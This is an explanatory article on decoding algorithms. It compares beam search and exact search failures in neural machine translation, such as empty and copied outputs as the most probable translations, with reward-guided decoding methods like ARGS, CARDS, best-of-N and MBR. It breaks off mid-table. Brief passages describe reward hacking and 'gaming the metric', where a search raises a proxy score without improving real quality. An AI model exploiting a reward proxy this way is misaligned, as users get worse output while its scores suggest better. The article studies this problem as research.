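# Lessons from machine translation decoding failures for reward-guided text generation

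## How translation decoders and reward-guided decoders search for text

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, and a decoding algorithm uses those probabilities to choose the output. Two algorithms running on the same model can produce quite different texts. Machine translation researchers have long worked on decoding, mostly with algorithms that look for the translation with the highest model probability. Reward-guided text generation is newer and is common with chatbots and models that solve mathematics problems. A second model, the reward model, scores text for quality, and the decoder uses those scores to steer the output without changing the language model.

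Translation decoders and reward-guided decoders share a structure. A *base model* proposes text, a *scorer* rates each candidate, and the decoder searches for text with a high score. In classical translation, the base model is the translation model, and the scorer is that model's own log-probability. In reward-guided generation, the base model is the language model before any reward is applied, and the scorer is a reward model, alone or added to the log-probability. In both cases, the score stands in for the *true quality* people ultimately care about, meaning whether a bilingual reader would approve the translation, or whether the answer is helpful or correct. Decoders use a stand-in because a search compares thousands of candidates, too many for a person to judge.

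### Tokens and the probability of a sequence

Models write in *tokens*: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a source sentence or prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, the base model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A special end token closes the text. By the chain rule, the probability of a complete output $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ is the product of these step probabilities. Decoders usually work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

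$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

A *prefix* is the sequence of tokens generated so far in an unfinished output. Its log-probability is the same sum taken over only those tokens, so a decoder can keep a running total.

Computing this sum for every possible output and taking the largest is impractical because there are too many outputs. *Neural Machine Translation*, a survey by Stahlberg (2019), illustrates this with 32,000 possible tokens at each of 20 positions, which gives $32{,}000^{20}$ sequences, or roughly $10^{90}$, compared with about $10^{82}$ atoms in the observable universe. Practical decoders therefore build the text from left to right and score only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

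### Greedy decoding and beam search

Suppose a translation model must render the French *merci beaucoup* in exactly two English words, each of them one token, with these invented probabilities:

| First word | Probability | Second word | Probability | Whole phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 0.40 | lots | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| | | heaps | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| | | loads | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Much | 0.35 | obliged | 0.60 | 0.21 |
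| | | appreciated | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Many | 0.25 | thanks | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| | | cheers | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. In the example tree, it chooses "Thanks", then "lots", and ends with a phrase of probability 0.16, although two other phrases are more probable. It misses them because "Thanks" is the most probable first word but has no strong continuation, and greedy decoding never revises an earlier choice. Translation researchers call this the garden-path problem.

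Beam search lowers the risk by carrying several prefixes forward at once. At each step, it extends every kept prefix with every token in the vocabulary, ranks the extensions by their log-probability so far, and keeps the best few. The number it keeps is the *beam width*, and greedy decoding is beam search with a width of 1. With a width of 2, the first step keeps "Thanks" and "Much" and drops "Many". The second step compares five phrases and returns "Much obliged", with a probability of 0.21. With a width of 3, the search keeps all three first words and finds "Many thanks", with a probability of 0.24. This is the most probable phrase in the tree, with a log-probability of −1.43 against −1.83 for the greedy phrase.

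In this tree, each wider beam finds a more probable phrase. This is usually the case but not guaranteed, and Stahlberg points out that beam search can return a less probable output than greedy decoding. This can happen when several extensions of another prefix push the greedy prefix off the beam. If those extensions have only low-probability continuations, while the greedy prefix would have had continuations with probability near 1, the wider search returns a less probable output.

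Beam search is still the usual method in translation. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) gives a typical width of 4 to 10 in production systems. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Tokens* that beam search suits tasks whose output length is fairly predictable. It suits open-ended dialogue less well. General-purpose language models more often use greedy decoding or *sampling*, which draws each next token at random according to the model's probabilities. Reward-guided methods also use sampling to get several different candidates from one base model.

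### What a reward model learns

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers usually build one from a language model, by replacing the layer that predicts tokens with a layer that outputs a score. The training data are mostly comparisons. For a prompt $x$ they hold a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, and training adjusts the reward function $r$ so as to reduce the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over all pairs:

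$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability that an annotator picks $y^+$. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, that probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that the formula uses only the difference, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. A reward of 3.2 therefore has meaning only in comparison with the reward of another response to the same prompt.

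In *ARGS*, Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024) trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, a public dataset with 112,000 training examples in which crowd workers had marked the more helpful and harmless of two replies. On validation data, the model ranked 74.58% of the pairs as the annotators had, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Some of the remaining disagreement is presumably noise in the annotations, but a search guided by this model still relies on rankings that differ from the annotators' for about one pair in four.

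A model that learns to score complete responses, as this one did, is an *outcome reward model*. A *process reward model* (PRM) scores each step of an unfinished response, such as each line of a mathematical solution. Some PRMs learn from labels that mark whether each step is correct, such as those human experts supplied for the PRM800K dataset. Others learn to predict the chance that the solution will reach the right answer if it continues from that step. Developers estimate this chance by having a model finish the solution many times and counting the successes. Liu and colleagues warn that the two measures can disagree, because a logically correct step need not make a correct final answer more likely.

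PRMs can also rank finished solutions. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared a reward model trained on steps with one trained on outcomes by using each to pick one solution out of 500. The model trained on steps picked clearly better solutions.

The idea of scoring a prefix by where it is likely to lead has a general form, the *value function*. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, define it as the expected final reward when the base model completes the prefix:

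$$V(x, y_{1:t}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x, y) \mid \text{the base model continues from } y_{1:t} \,\big]$$

Here $y_{1:t}$ is the prefix made of the first $t$ tokens. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a long text, so developers train a model to predict it.

### Three ways to put the reward into the search

Reward-guided decoders differ mainly in how much text the base model writes between one score and the next. Token-level guidance scores at every token. The version in *ARGS* runs like this:

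1. Take the $k$ most probable next tokens under the base model.
2. Append each of them to the prefix and run the reward model on the result.
3. Give each token $v$ the score $\log P(v \mid x, y_{1:t}) + w \cdot r(x, [y_{1:t}, v])$.
4. Append the token with the highest score and repeat until the response is complete.

The weight $w$ sets how much log-probability the decoder will give up for a unit of reward, and at $w = 0$ the procedure is greedy decoding. Khanov and colleagues used $w = 1.5$ and $k = 10$ in their main tests with LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model. A variant instead samples the token with probability proportional to $P(v \mid x, y_{1:t}) \exp(w \cdot r)$, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) still gives this as the general form of token-level guidance.

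The *merci beaucoup* tree shows the effect. Suppose a reward model gives 0.2 to "Thanks", 0.1 to "Much" and 0.8 to "Many". With $w = 1$ the totals are −0.72, −0.95 and −0.59, so the decoder now starts with "Many" and finds the best phrase without beam search. With $w = 0.5$ the totals are −0.82, −1.00 and −0.99, so it starts with "Thanks" again. The example assumes that a reward for the single word "Many" is meaningful. In *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) dispute this for reward models trained only on complete responses.

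Segment-level guidance lets the base model write a longer run of tokens, a *segment*, before the scorer comes in. Mudgal and colleagues use blocks of fixed length:

1. Sample $K$ continuations of $M$ tokens each from the base model.
2. Score the prefix together with each continuation, using a trained value function.
3. Keep the best continuation, discard the others, and repeat until a kept block contains the end token.

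The score no longer includes the base model's log-probability, but that probability still matters because the $K$ candidates will rarely include a continuation that the base model rarely samples.

*Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces CARDS, a method that samples one segment at a time and either accepts it or tries again. A segment ends where the base model's uncertainty about the next token rises above a threshold, on the theory that uncertainty is low inside a phrase and high at the start of a new one. An outcome reward model then scores the text so far, including the new segment. CARDS keeps the segment if the reward $r$ reaches a target $\tau$, and otherwise keeps it with probability $\exp((r - \tau)/\beta)$. A segment whose reward falls short by $\beta$ therefore has a 37% chance of being kept. A small $\beta$ makes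 the rule close to a strict cut-off.

Best-of-N waits until the end:

1. Sample $N$ complete responses from the base model.
2. Score each of them with the reward model.
3. Return the one with the highest score.

Choosing the best whole response is the limiting case of the block method. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the two are the same when the block is as long as the response.

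The costs differ a great deal. Li and colleagues counted model calls per response on HH-RLHF prompts, again with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model:

| Form | What the reward model scores | When | Base-model calls | Reward-model calls | Minutes per 100 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level (ARGS and a similar method) | Prefix plus each candidate token | At every token | 128 | 5,120 | 238.7 |
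| Segment-level (CARDS) | Prefix plus the new segment | After each sampled segment | 833 | 39 | 75.8 |
| Best-of-N | Complete responses | Once, at the end | 2,560 | 20 | 234.7 |

The first row is 128 tokens times 40 candidates per token, and the last row is 20 responses times 128 tokens per response. A reward call takes about as much compute as a base-model call here, because developers typically build the reward model from a language model of similar size. Token-level guidance uses most of its compute to score candidates, while best-of-N uses most of its compute to generate responses that it then discards.

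Best-of-N makes the user wait until all $N$ responses are complete, while a block method can release text after each block. Using a block method, Mudgal and colleagues reached the same reward as best-of-N with up to ten times fewer candidates per choice.

### The question both fields face

Reward-guided decoders are more like translation decoders than their terminology suggests. *From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes reward-guided search as a single algorithm that extends each kept prefix with several sampled candidates, scores the results, keeps the top few and repeats. The candidates can be tokens, sentences or whole responses. This is beam search with a reward in place of the log-probability, and *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) analyses beam search in that form.

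In classical translation, though, a single model both proposes and scores the text, so an error in its probabilities affects both steps. Reward-guided decoding adds a separate reward model with its own errors, and the base model limits which of those errors the search can reach.

A wider beam, more candidates per step or a larger $N$ will generally find text with a higher score. This helped in the toy tree because "Many thanks" is both the most probable phrase and the best translation, but the algorithm doesn't guarantee such a match. In translation, more exhaustive search often makes the output worse, and in the extreme case it returns an empty string. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) describes best-of-N as widely used but vulnerable to *reward hacking*, where the estimated reward rises but the response is no better. Wider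 beams can likewise select reasoning paths that score higher but are wrong (*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, 2026). Decoders in both fields maximise a score that is only a proxy for true quality. What determines whether better maximisation raises or lowers the true quality of the text?

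## Search error and model error in machine translation

Two kinds of error can lead a decoder to return a bad translation. A *search error* is a failure to return the complete output that the scorer ranks highest. A *scorer error* occurs when the scorer ranks a worse complete output above a better one. In classical translation the scorer is the translation model, so translation researchers call scorer errors *model errors*.

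In the *merci beaucoup* tree, greedy decoding makes a search error when it returns "Thanks lots", because the model gives "Many thanks" a higher probability. If the model had given "Thanks lots" the highest probability, the same output would have been a model error, and better search could not have fixed it. When the model scores a bad output highest, more search can make the result worse, because it can find that output where a weaker search would have missed it.

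Finding a complete output that scores higher than the returned one is enough to show a search error, without any judgement of quality. Failing to find one does not rule out an error, so counting all search errors requires *exact search*, which is guaranteed to return the highest-scoring output. When the score is the model's own probability, that output is the *mode*.

Detecting a model error requires a judgement of quality. A common check compares the model's log-probability for a human translation with its log-probability for the decoder's output. If the human translation is better but scores lower, the model has ranked the pair wrongly. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) made this comparison for English–French in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* and found that human translations scored much lower on average than beam search outputs. Not every such pair is an error, because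 the human translation isn't always better. When professional translators compared the two blind, they preferred the system's English–French translation in 46.4% of cases and the human one in 42.0%. For English–German, they preferred the human translation 80% of the time.

Most of the experiments below measure quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that counts the words and short phrases an output shares with a human reference translation. BLEU is also only a stand-in for quality. Ott and colleagues describe a valid French translation that scored badly because it used a synonym of a different grammatical gender, which changed the endings of surrounding words. Differences of a point or less deserve some caution, but many of the drops in these experiments are far larger.

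### The beam search curse

Before neural networks, statistical translation systems also used a beam, and widening it usually improved both model scores and translation quality, with diminishing returns. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) tested whether this still held for neural systems in eight translation directions. Wider beams still found translations with higher model scores, but in almost every direction BLEU peaked at some width and then fell. The best width was 4 for Czech–English and about 30 for English–Romanian.

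Dividing each score by the length of the output moved the best beam width to between 30 and 50 in almost all cases, but quality still fell at larger widths. Koehn and Knowles identified shorter translations as the main cause of the decline. Later papers call this pattern the *beam search curse*.

The beam search curse affects wide beams, but modest widening can still help. In *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026) translated from English into 124 languages with NLLB-200, a large multilingual model, using beam widths of 1, 3, 5 and 7. Roughly half of the languages did best at width 7, so a single default width suits many of them poorly. Because of the earlier findings, they did not try wider beams.

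### Exact search and the empty translation

A fall in quality at width 100 leaves open what the model's top-scoring outputs look like, since a beam of 100 can still miss them. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, answered this with an exact search that is too slow for everyday translation but fast enough for analysis. It works as follows:

1. Run ordinary beam search and take the log-probability of its output as a lower bound, $\gamma$.
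2. Explore the tree of possible outputs depth-first, following one prefix as far as it will go before turning to the next, and trying the end token first at every step.
3. Abandon any prefix whose log-probability is below $\gamma$.
4. Whenever a complete output scores above $\gamma$, raise $\gamma$ to that output's score.
5. When no prefixes are left, return the best complete output found.

Abandoning prefixes is safe because a text's log-probability can only fall as the text grows. Each new token adds the logarithm of a probability below 1, which is a negative number:

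$$\log P(y_{1:t+1} \mid x) = \log P(y_{1:t} \mid x) + \log P(y_{t+1} \mid y_{1:t}, x) < \log P(y_{1:t} \mid x)$$

A prefix below the bound therefore has no continuation above it. In the *merci beaucoup* tree, a beam of width 2 gives a bound of 0.21, the probability of "Much obliged". The prefix "Many" has a probability of 0.25, so the search has to extend it, and finds "Many thanks" at 0.24. If "Many" had a probability of 0.20, the search could discard it without scoring any second word.

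This pruning rule would not be safe with a reward model, whose score can rise as well as fall with each new token. A low-reward prefix may still lead to the best response.

Stahlberg and Byrne ran the search on all 2,169 sentences of an English–German news test set, with a Transformer, the standard neural architecture for translation:

| Search | Sentences with a search error | Empty outputs | BLEU | Length ratio |
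|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.6% | 0.0% | 29.3 | 1.02 |
| Beam width 10 | 57.7% | 0.0% | 30.3 | 1.00 |
| Exact | 0.0% | 51.8% | 2.1 | 0.06 |

Stahlberg and Byrne found that for more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation under the model was empty, containing only the end token. Beam search with width 10 avoided this only because it missed the top-scoring output in 57.7% of cases. Search errors are not good in themselves, since going from greedy decoding to width 10 removed some of them and raised BLEU by one point. Increasing the width to 100 took ten times as long and still left search errors in 53.62% of sentences. They concluded that neural translation needs "just the right amount of beam search errors", which they considered highly unsatisfactory.

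The problem was not peculiar to one network. They repeated the test with a recurrent network (LSTM), a convolutional one (SliceNet) and a larger, highly tuned Transformer:

| Model | Empty output has the highest probability | Search errors, beam width 10 | BLEU, beam width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Big | 25.8% | 32.1% | 31.7 |
| SliceNet | 41.2% | 46.0% | 28.8 |
| LSTM | 47.7% | 58.4% | 28.6 |
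| Transformer Base | 51.8% | 57.7% | 30.3 |

The best system had the fewest empty modes, but they still affected a quarter of its sentences.

A model's most probable output can still have a very low probability. Suppose a good translation has twenty tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.6, which is reasonable when several wordings are acceptable. The whole translation then has a probability of $0.6^{20}$, or about 0.000037. If the model gives a probability of 0.0001 to stopping immediately, the empty output is nearly three times as probable as the good translation. Sampling from this model would return an empty output about once in 10,000 attempts, while exact search would return it every time.

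With the same numbers, a narrow beam avoids the empty output. After one token, the good translation's prefix has probability 0.6 and the empty output has probability 0.0001. The prefix stays more probable until its nineteenth token. By then, ten or so other prefixes will have pushed the empty output off the narrow beam, if it was ever there. A much wider beam can keep the empty output until the longer candidates become less probable than it is.

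Longer sentences make the problem worse. At forty tokens, the good translation's probability is about $1.3 \times 10^{-9}$, so the empty output scores higher even if the model gives stopping immediately a probability of only one in a hundred million. This fits the results of Stahlberg and Byrne, whose model gave its highest probability to the empty output for almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens. The discussion of length bias covers why models put too much probability on short outputs and how well length corrections work.

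### Copies of the source sentence

Copies of the source sentence, like short outputs, can be bad translations with high probability. Translation datasets often include text gathered automatically from the web, and some pairs repeat the source sentence as its own translation. Ott and colleagues counted a pair as a copy if its two sides shared at least half of their words, and found that copies made up between 1.1% and 2.0% of two standard training sets. In English–French translation, the share of outputs that were copies rose from 2.6% with greedy decoding to 2.9% at beam width 5, 3.2% at width 10 and 3.5% at width 20.

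To see whether the copies caused the loss of quality, they took a small English–German training set with no copies and replaced a chosen fraction of the translations with the source sentence. When 1% of the training pairs were copies, BLEU fell by 3.3 points at beam width 20. At 10%, every beam search lost more than half of its BLEU score, while the score for greedy decoding fell less.

The token probabilities explain the difference. The model gave a low probability to starting with the first word of the source, about equal to the true rate of copying in the data. But after about three copied words, it gave a probability close to 1 to copying the next word too. With invented numbers, a copy with a first token at 0.01 and nineteen more at 0.99 has a total probability of 0.0083, more than two hundred times that of a good twenty-token translation at 0.6 per token. A narrow beam drops the copy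 at the first word, while a wide beam keeps it long enough for its total probability to exceed that of every other candidate.

On the copy-free training set, BLEU rose as the beam widened. On the full dataset, Ott and colleagues greatly reduced the decline in BLEU at wider beams by filtering out poor training pairs and barring finished outputs that overlapped too much with the source.

Another of their experiments replaced beam search with sampling. They drew up to 10,000 translations per sentence and kept the one with the highest model probability, which amounts to best-of-N with log-probability as the scorer. Beyond a certain number of samples, BLEU fell as the selected translations became more probable. Shorter translations explain little of this decline, because BLEU's penalty for short output barely changed between 300 and 10,000 samples. Since the experiment didn't use beam search,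 the decline doesn't depend on it.

Empty outputs and copies both contain an improbable early choice followed by very probable ones or by nothing. Cohen and Beck (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models*, looked for this pattern in three text-generation tasks. Wider beams returned more sequences that began with very unlikely tokens and continued with likely ones, and these sequences tended to be worse than less probable sequences without the pattern. When they prevented beam search from choosing tokens far less probable than the most probable one available, quality no longer fell at large widths. Their constraint restricted which outputs the search could reach without changing the model's probabilities.

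### Where the fault lies

Researchers largely agree on these results but not on what they mean. Stahlberg and Byrne attribute them to the model, arguing that one that ranks an empty output above every translation has failed to learn that a translation must carry the meaning of its source. Ott and colleagues found separate evidence that model probabilities are inaccurate. Pairs of human translations of the same English sentence into French had an average BLEU of 44.5 with each other, while pairs of samples from the model reached only 28.6. The model was spreading probability over far more varied outputs than human translators produce, which lowers the probability of each good translation.

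Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argue against searching for the mode, the model's most probable output, which is what MAP (maximum a posteriori) decoding does. They drew 1,000 samples per sentence from models for six translation directions. Between 2.8% and 33.3% of test sentences had at least one empty sample, and those sentences averaged only 1.2 empty samples per thousand. The models' samples also had roughly the same lengths and word frequencies as human translations, while beam search outputs were usually shorter. On this view, the model has learned translation reasonably well, and the mode is a rare outcome that represents almost none of what it learned.

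Their alternative, *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, was to sample 30 translations and return the one most similar, on average, to all the samples. An empty output resembles none of the others, so it has almost no chance of being chosen. On test data for Nepali and Sinhala, where training text is scarce, the method averaged 26.0 on the overlap metric METEOR, against 24.3 for beam search. On German it scored lower than beam search, 34.4 against 37.1. The comparison somewhat favors this method, because METEOR was used both to choose its translations and to grade them. A single random sample was worse on average than beam search in every translation direction, so a good overall distribution does not make individual samples good.

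*Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees that a model should stand or fall by its whole distribution, but asks what makes modes bad in the first place. An answer comes from Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, who show that even a perfectly trained model can have a bad mode. Suppose there are $N$ good outputs, all equally likely, and that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training examples are noise, drawn evenly from 10 bad outputs. A perfect model gives each good output a probability of $(1-\varepsilon)/N$ and each bad one $\varepsilon/10$. The mode is a good output only if

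$$\frac{\varepsilon}{10} < \frac{1-\varepsilon}{N}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \varepsilon < \frac{10}{N+10}$$

For a simple sentence with 20 good translations, almost one-third of the data can be noise before the mode becomes a bad output. For a scientific abstract that someone could write in $2^{100}$ acceptable ways, the limit is about $8 \times 10^{-30}$, and no real dataset is that clean. The limit is so low because the probability of good outputs is spread over an enormous number of variants, while the probability of bad outputs is concentrated on a few.

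The theory predicts that open-ended tasks will have worse modes than tasks with one right answer. To test this on language models, Yoshida and colleagues ran exact search on three versions of LLaMA-7B with 1,000 instructions. The original model, which had no training in following instructions, had an empty mode for 70.7% of them. Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions trained to answer instructions, had empty modes for 16% and 7.7%. When the original model's mode was not empty, the instruction was usually a factual question with a single answer. For Alpaca and Guanaco, the empty modes came mainly from open-ended requests. In their translation model, the probability of an empty output fell as source sentences got longer, but far more slowly than the probability of any one full translation.

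This argument weakens the inference from a bad mode to a bad model, but it doesn't show that the models are sound. The measurements by Ott and colleagues show a misfit, which makes a bad mode more likely by lowering the probability of good translations.

A further account starts from the success of narrow beams. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, propose that beam search works because it adds a useful preference of its own. They define the *surprisal* of a token as $u_t = -\log P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$, so that an improbable token has a high surprisal. They then subtract a penalty from the usual score:

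$$\log P(y \mid x) - \lambda \sum_{t} \Big( u_t(y_t) - \min_{y'} u_t(y') \Big)^2$$

The penalty grows with the gap between each chosen token and the most probable token at that step. With $\lambda = 0$, the best output is the mode. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the best output becomes the one greedy decoding returns. A version of the penalty for sets of outputs gives beam search in the same limit. Narrow beams therefore behave like an exact search for probable text that contains no very surprising token. Meister and colleagues connect this to a hypothesis from cognitive science that speakers prefer to spread information evenly over a sentence.

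In the earlier example, a small penalty is enough to rank the good translation above the empty output. The empty output has a log-probability of −9.2 and the good translation −10.2. The good translation incurs no penalty if each of its tokens was the most probable choice at its step. The end token has a surprisal of 9.2, compared with 0.5 for the most probable first token, so the squared gap is about 76. With $\lambda = 0.02$, the empty output's score drops to −10.7, below that of the good translation. The copy's first token is less surprising than the end token, so ranking the good translation above the copy takes a $\lambda$ of about 0.33.

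In their English–French experiments, ordinary beam search fell from 36.42 BLEU at width 5 to 14.66 at width 500. With the best of their penalties, it scored 36.35 at width 500. Exact search with a strong enough penalty also came close to the best beam search results. These experiments are good evidence about what narrow beams contribute, and they fit what Cohen and Beck found when they barred improbable choices. They are weaker evidence about why the model gives bad outputs a high probability, so they are compatible with either of the other explanations.

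### Changing the scorer instead of the search

If exact search fails because probability has to be split among many good translations, it should work with a scoring method that doesn't require the split. *Jam or Cream First?* (Stahlberg and Kumar, 2022) introduces such a method, called SCONES. A standard translation model ends in a *softmax* layer, which forces the probabilities of all possible next tokens to add up to 1, so two equally good synonyms can get at most 0.5 each. SCONES gives each token a separate probability of being a valid continuation, so both synonyms can get 0.95. Multiplying 0.95 across twenty tokens gives about 0.36, far above any plausible score for an empty output.

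Training still uses one reference translation per sentence. One term of the loss raises the probability of the reference token, and another, weighted by $\alpha$, lowers the probability of every other token in the vocabulary. A small $\alpha$ penalizes these other tokens only lightly, since some of them may also be good.

The table gives BLEU for three of the six directions they tested, with $\alpha = 0.2$:

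| Direction | Softmax, beam width 4 | Softmax, exact search | SCONES, beam width 4 | SCONES, exact search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 39.6 | 23.7 | 39.3 | 39.1 |
| English–German | 39.4 | 15.6 | 38.9 | 37.2 |
| Lithuanian–English | 26.9 | 14.2 | 27.9 | 25.6 |

Exact search lowered BLEU on German–English by 16 points for the softmax model and by 0.2 points for SCONES. SCONES also made fewer search errors as the beam widened. With $\alpha$ set to 1, however, exact search did about as badly with SCONES as with the softmax model.

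Stahlberg and Kumar also controlled the ambiguity directly by using an older statistical model to generate artificial English-like translations of German sentences, varying the randomness in the choice and order of words. As the randomness grew, exact search produced much worse translations with the softmax model, but the decline was much smaller with SCONES at $\alpha = 0.2$. On the most random data, exact search with SCONES reached its computing limit for about a quarter of the sentences. In those cases they used the best translation found so far, so the results for that data are less certain.

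On the same translation task, exact search can therefore ruin the output or barely affect it, depending on how the developers trained the scorer. Results from older statistical systems and from the copy-free training data of Ott and colleagues also suggest this. Some scorer error remains even with SCONES, since exact search was slightly worse than beam search in all six directions. The settings of $\alpha$ with the lowest error counts also didn't give the best translations. The best greedy BLEU on development data came from settings between 0.5 and 1.0.

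For reward-guided generation, this result is partly reassuring. A reward model's scores don't have to sum to a fixed total, so many good responses can all score highly, much as in SCONES. The mechanism that makes an empty translation the mode should therefore not arise when the reward alone ranks the candidates. It can return when a decoder adds the base model's log-probability to the reward, as token-level guidance in *ARGS* does. A reward model can also have errors that don't come from dividing probability among responses.

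### Likelihood search in large language models

The beam search curse has also appeared in language models that solve problems by writing out their reasoning. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared decoding methods on eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters. The tests were AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Both have definite answers, so true quality can be measured by correctness, without a metric like BLEU.

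The beam search kept the most probable partial solutions. Accuracy dropped sharply at beam widths above 2 for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained for reasoning, and fell more gradually for two general-purpose models without such training. For GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B, which handle long reasoning better, accuracy stayed flat or declined. Widening the beam required more computation for each extra prefix but did not improve accuracy for any of these models.

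Agarwal and colleagues also compared beam search at width 8 with majority voting, which samples eight solutions and returns the most common final answer. They report beam search results for seven of the eight models. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Model | AIME 2024, beam | AIME 2024, voting | GPQA, beam | GPQA, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 26.7 | 43.3 | 56.6 | 58.1 |
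| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0 | 83.3 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| R1-32B | 60.0 | 80.0 | 59.6 | 64.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 76.7 | 83.3 | 68.2 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.3 | 90.0 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.3 | 83.3 | 66.7 | 70.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73.3 | 80.0 | 71.7 | 72.2 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points and the smaller gaps could be due to chance. The 50-point gap for Qwen3-235B is 15 problems. Voting did better than beam search for all seven models on AIME 2024, but on GPQA the differences were small and QwQ-32B did slightly better with beam search. Voting's advantage recalls Eikema and Aziz's argument, because voting uses many samples from the model's distribution, while beam search looks for the most probable output.

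The experiment shows that the pattern extends beyond translation and beyond BLEU, but it doesn't establish that the cause is the same as in translation. Without exact search, nobody can tell how many search errors the wider beams removed, or whether the most probable solutions are short, repetitive or wrong.

These systems scored translations only by the language model's probability, without a reward model, and accuracy still fell as the beam widened. A similar fall in a reward-guided system is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the search has exploited a flaw in the reward model. If the decoder's score includes the base model's log-probability, that term alone could cause the fall. A fair test would be to run the same search without the reward.

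## Translation systems that search for a high quality-metric score

Because the most probable translation is often a poor one, some translation researchers scored candidates with a learned quality metric instead of log-probability. Two widely used metrics, COMET and BLEURT, are neural networks trained on human ratings of translations. BLEURT compares a candidate with a reference translation, and COMET also uses the source sentence. A *quality estimation* model, such as CometKiwi, predicts quality from the source and the candidate, without a reference.

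Like a reward model, these metrics score generated text, although they usually learn from numerical ratings rather than comparisons. In *QUEST*, Faria, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use the same notation for metrics and reward models, and warn that returning only the highest-scoring translation increases the chance of "gaming the metric".

### Two ways to choose among samples

*Quality-estimation reranking* is best-of-N with a quality estimation model as the reward model.

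*Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding*, the method Eikema and Aziz proposed as an alternative to searching for the mode, can use metrics that need a reference. No human reference exists for a new sentence, so the decoder uses the model's own samples as *pseudo-references*. From a set of candidates $C$ and a set of pseudo-references $S$, it returns

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{h \in C} \; \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{r \in S} u(h, r)$$

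where $u(h, r)$ is the metric's score for candidate $h$ against pseudo-reference $r$. Usually the same samples fill both sets. The average estimates how well a candidate would score against a random translation from the base model. It can stand in for a score against human references only if the model's translations are distributed roughly as human ones are.

Suppose the source is *Der Zug fährt um 15 Uhr ab* ("The train leaves at 3 pm") and the base model produces three samples. With invented metric scores, the calculation is:

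| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: The train leaves at 3 pm. | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| B: At 3 pm the train departs. | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| C: The train departs at 5 pm. | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

The decoder returns A. Candidate C scores lower because its departure time differs from the one in the other two samples, and the metric penalises that difference heavily. With $N$ samples, MBR decoding requires about $N^2$ comparisons, while quality-estimation reranking requires only $N$ scores.

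### What professional translators preferred

Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, tested MBR decoding with several metrics, using 1,000 samples per sentence. Professional translators then marked the errors in the output. A major error counted 5 points and most minor errors 1 point, so a lower score is better. The English–German results were:

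| Output | BLEU | BLEURT v0.2 | Log-probability | Error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 31.5 | 75.6 | −38.0 | 0.39 |
| Beam search, width 4 | 34.3 | 71.6 | −11.5 | 2.03 |
| MBR with BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | −11.2 | 1.86 |
| MBR with chrF | 34.2 | 71.4 | −13.2 | 2.14 |
| MBR with YiSi | 34.2 | 71.6 | −11.4 | 2.45 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.1 | 29.2 | 77.1 | −18.7 | 1.57 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 25.4 | 79.0 | −24.4 | 1.66 |

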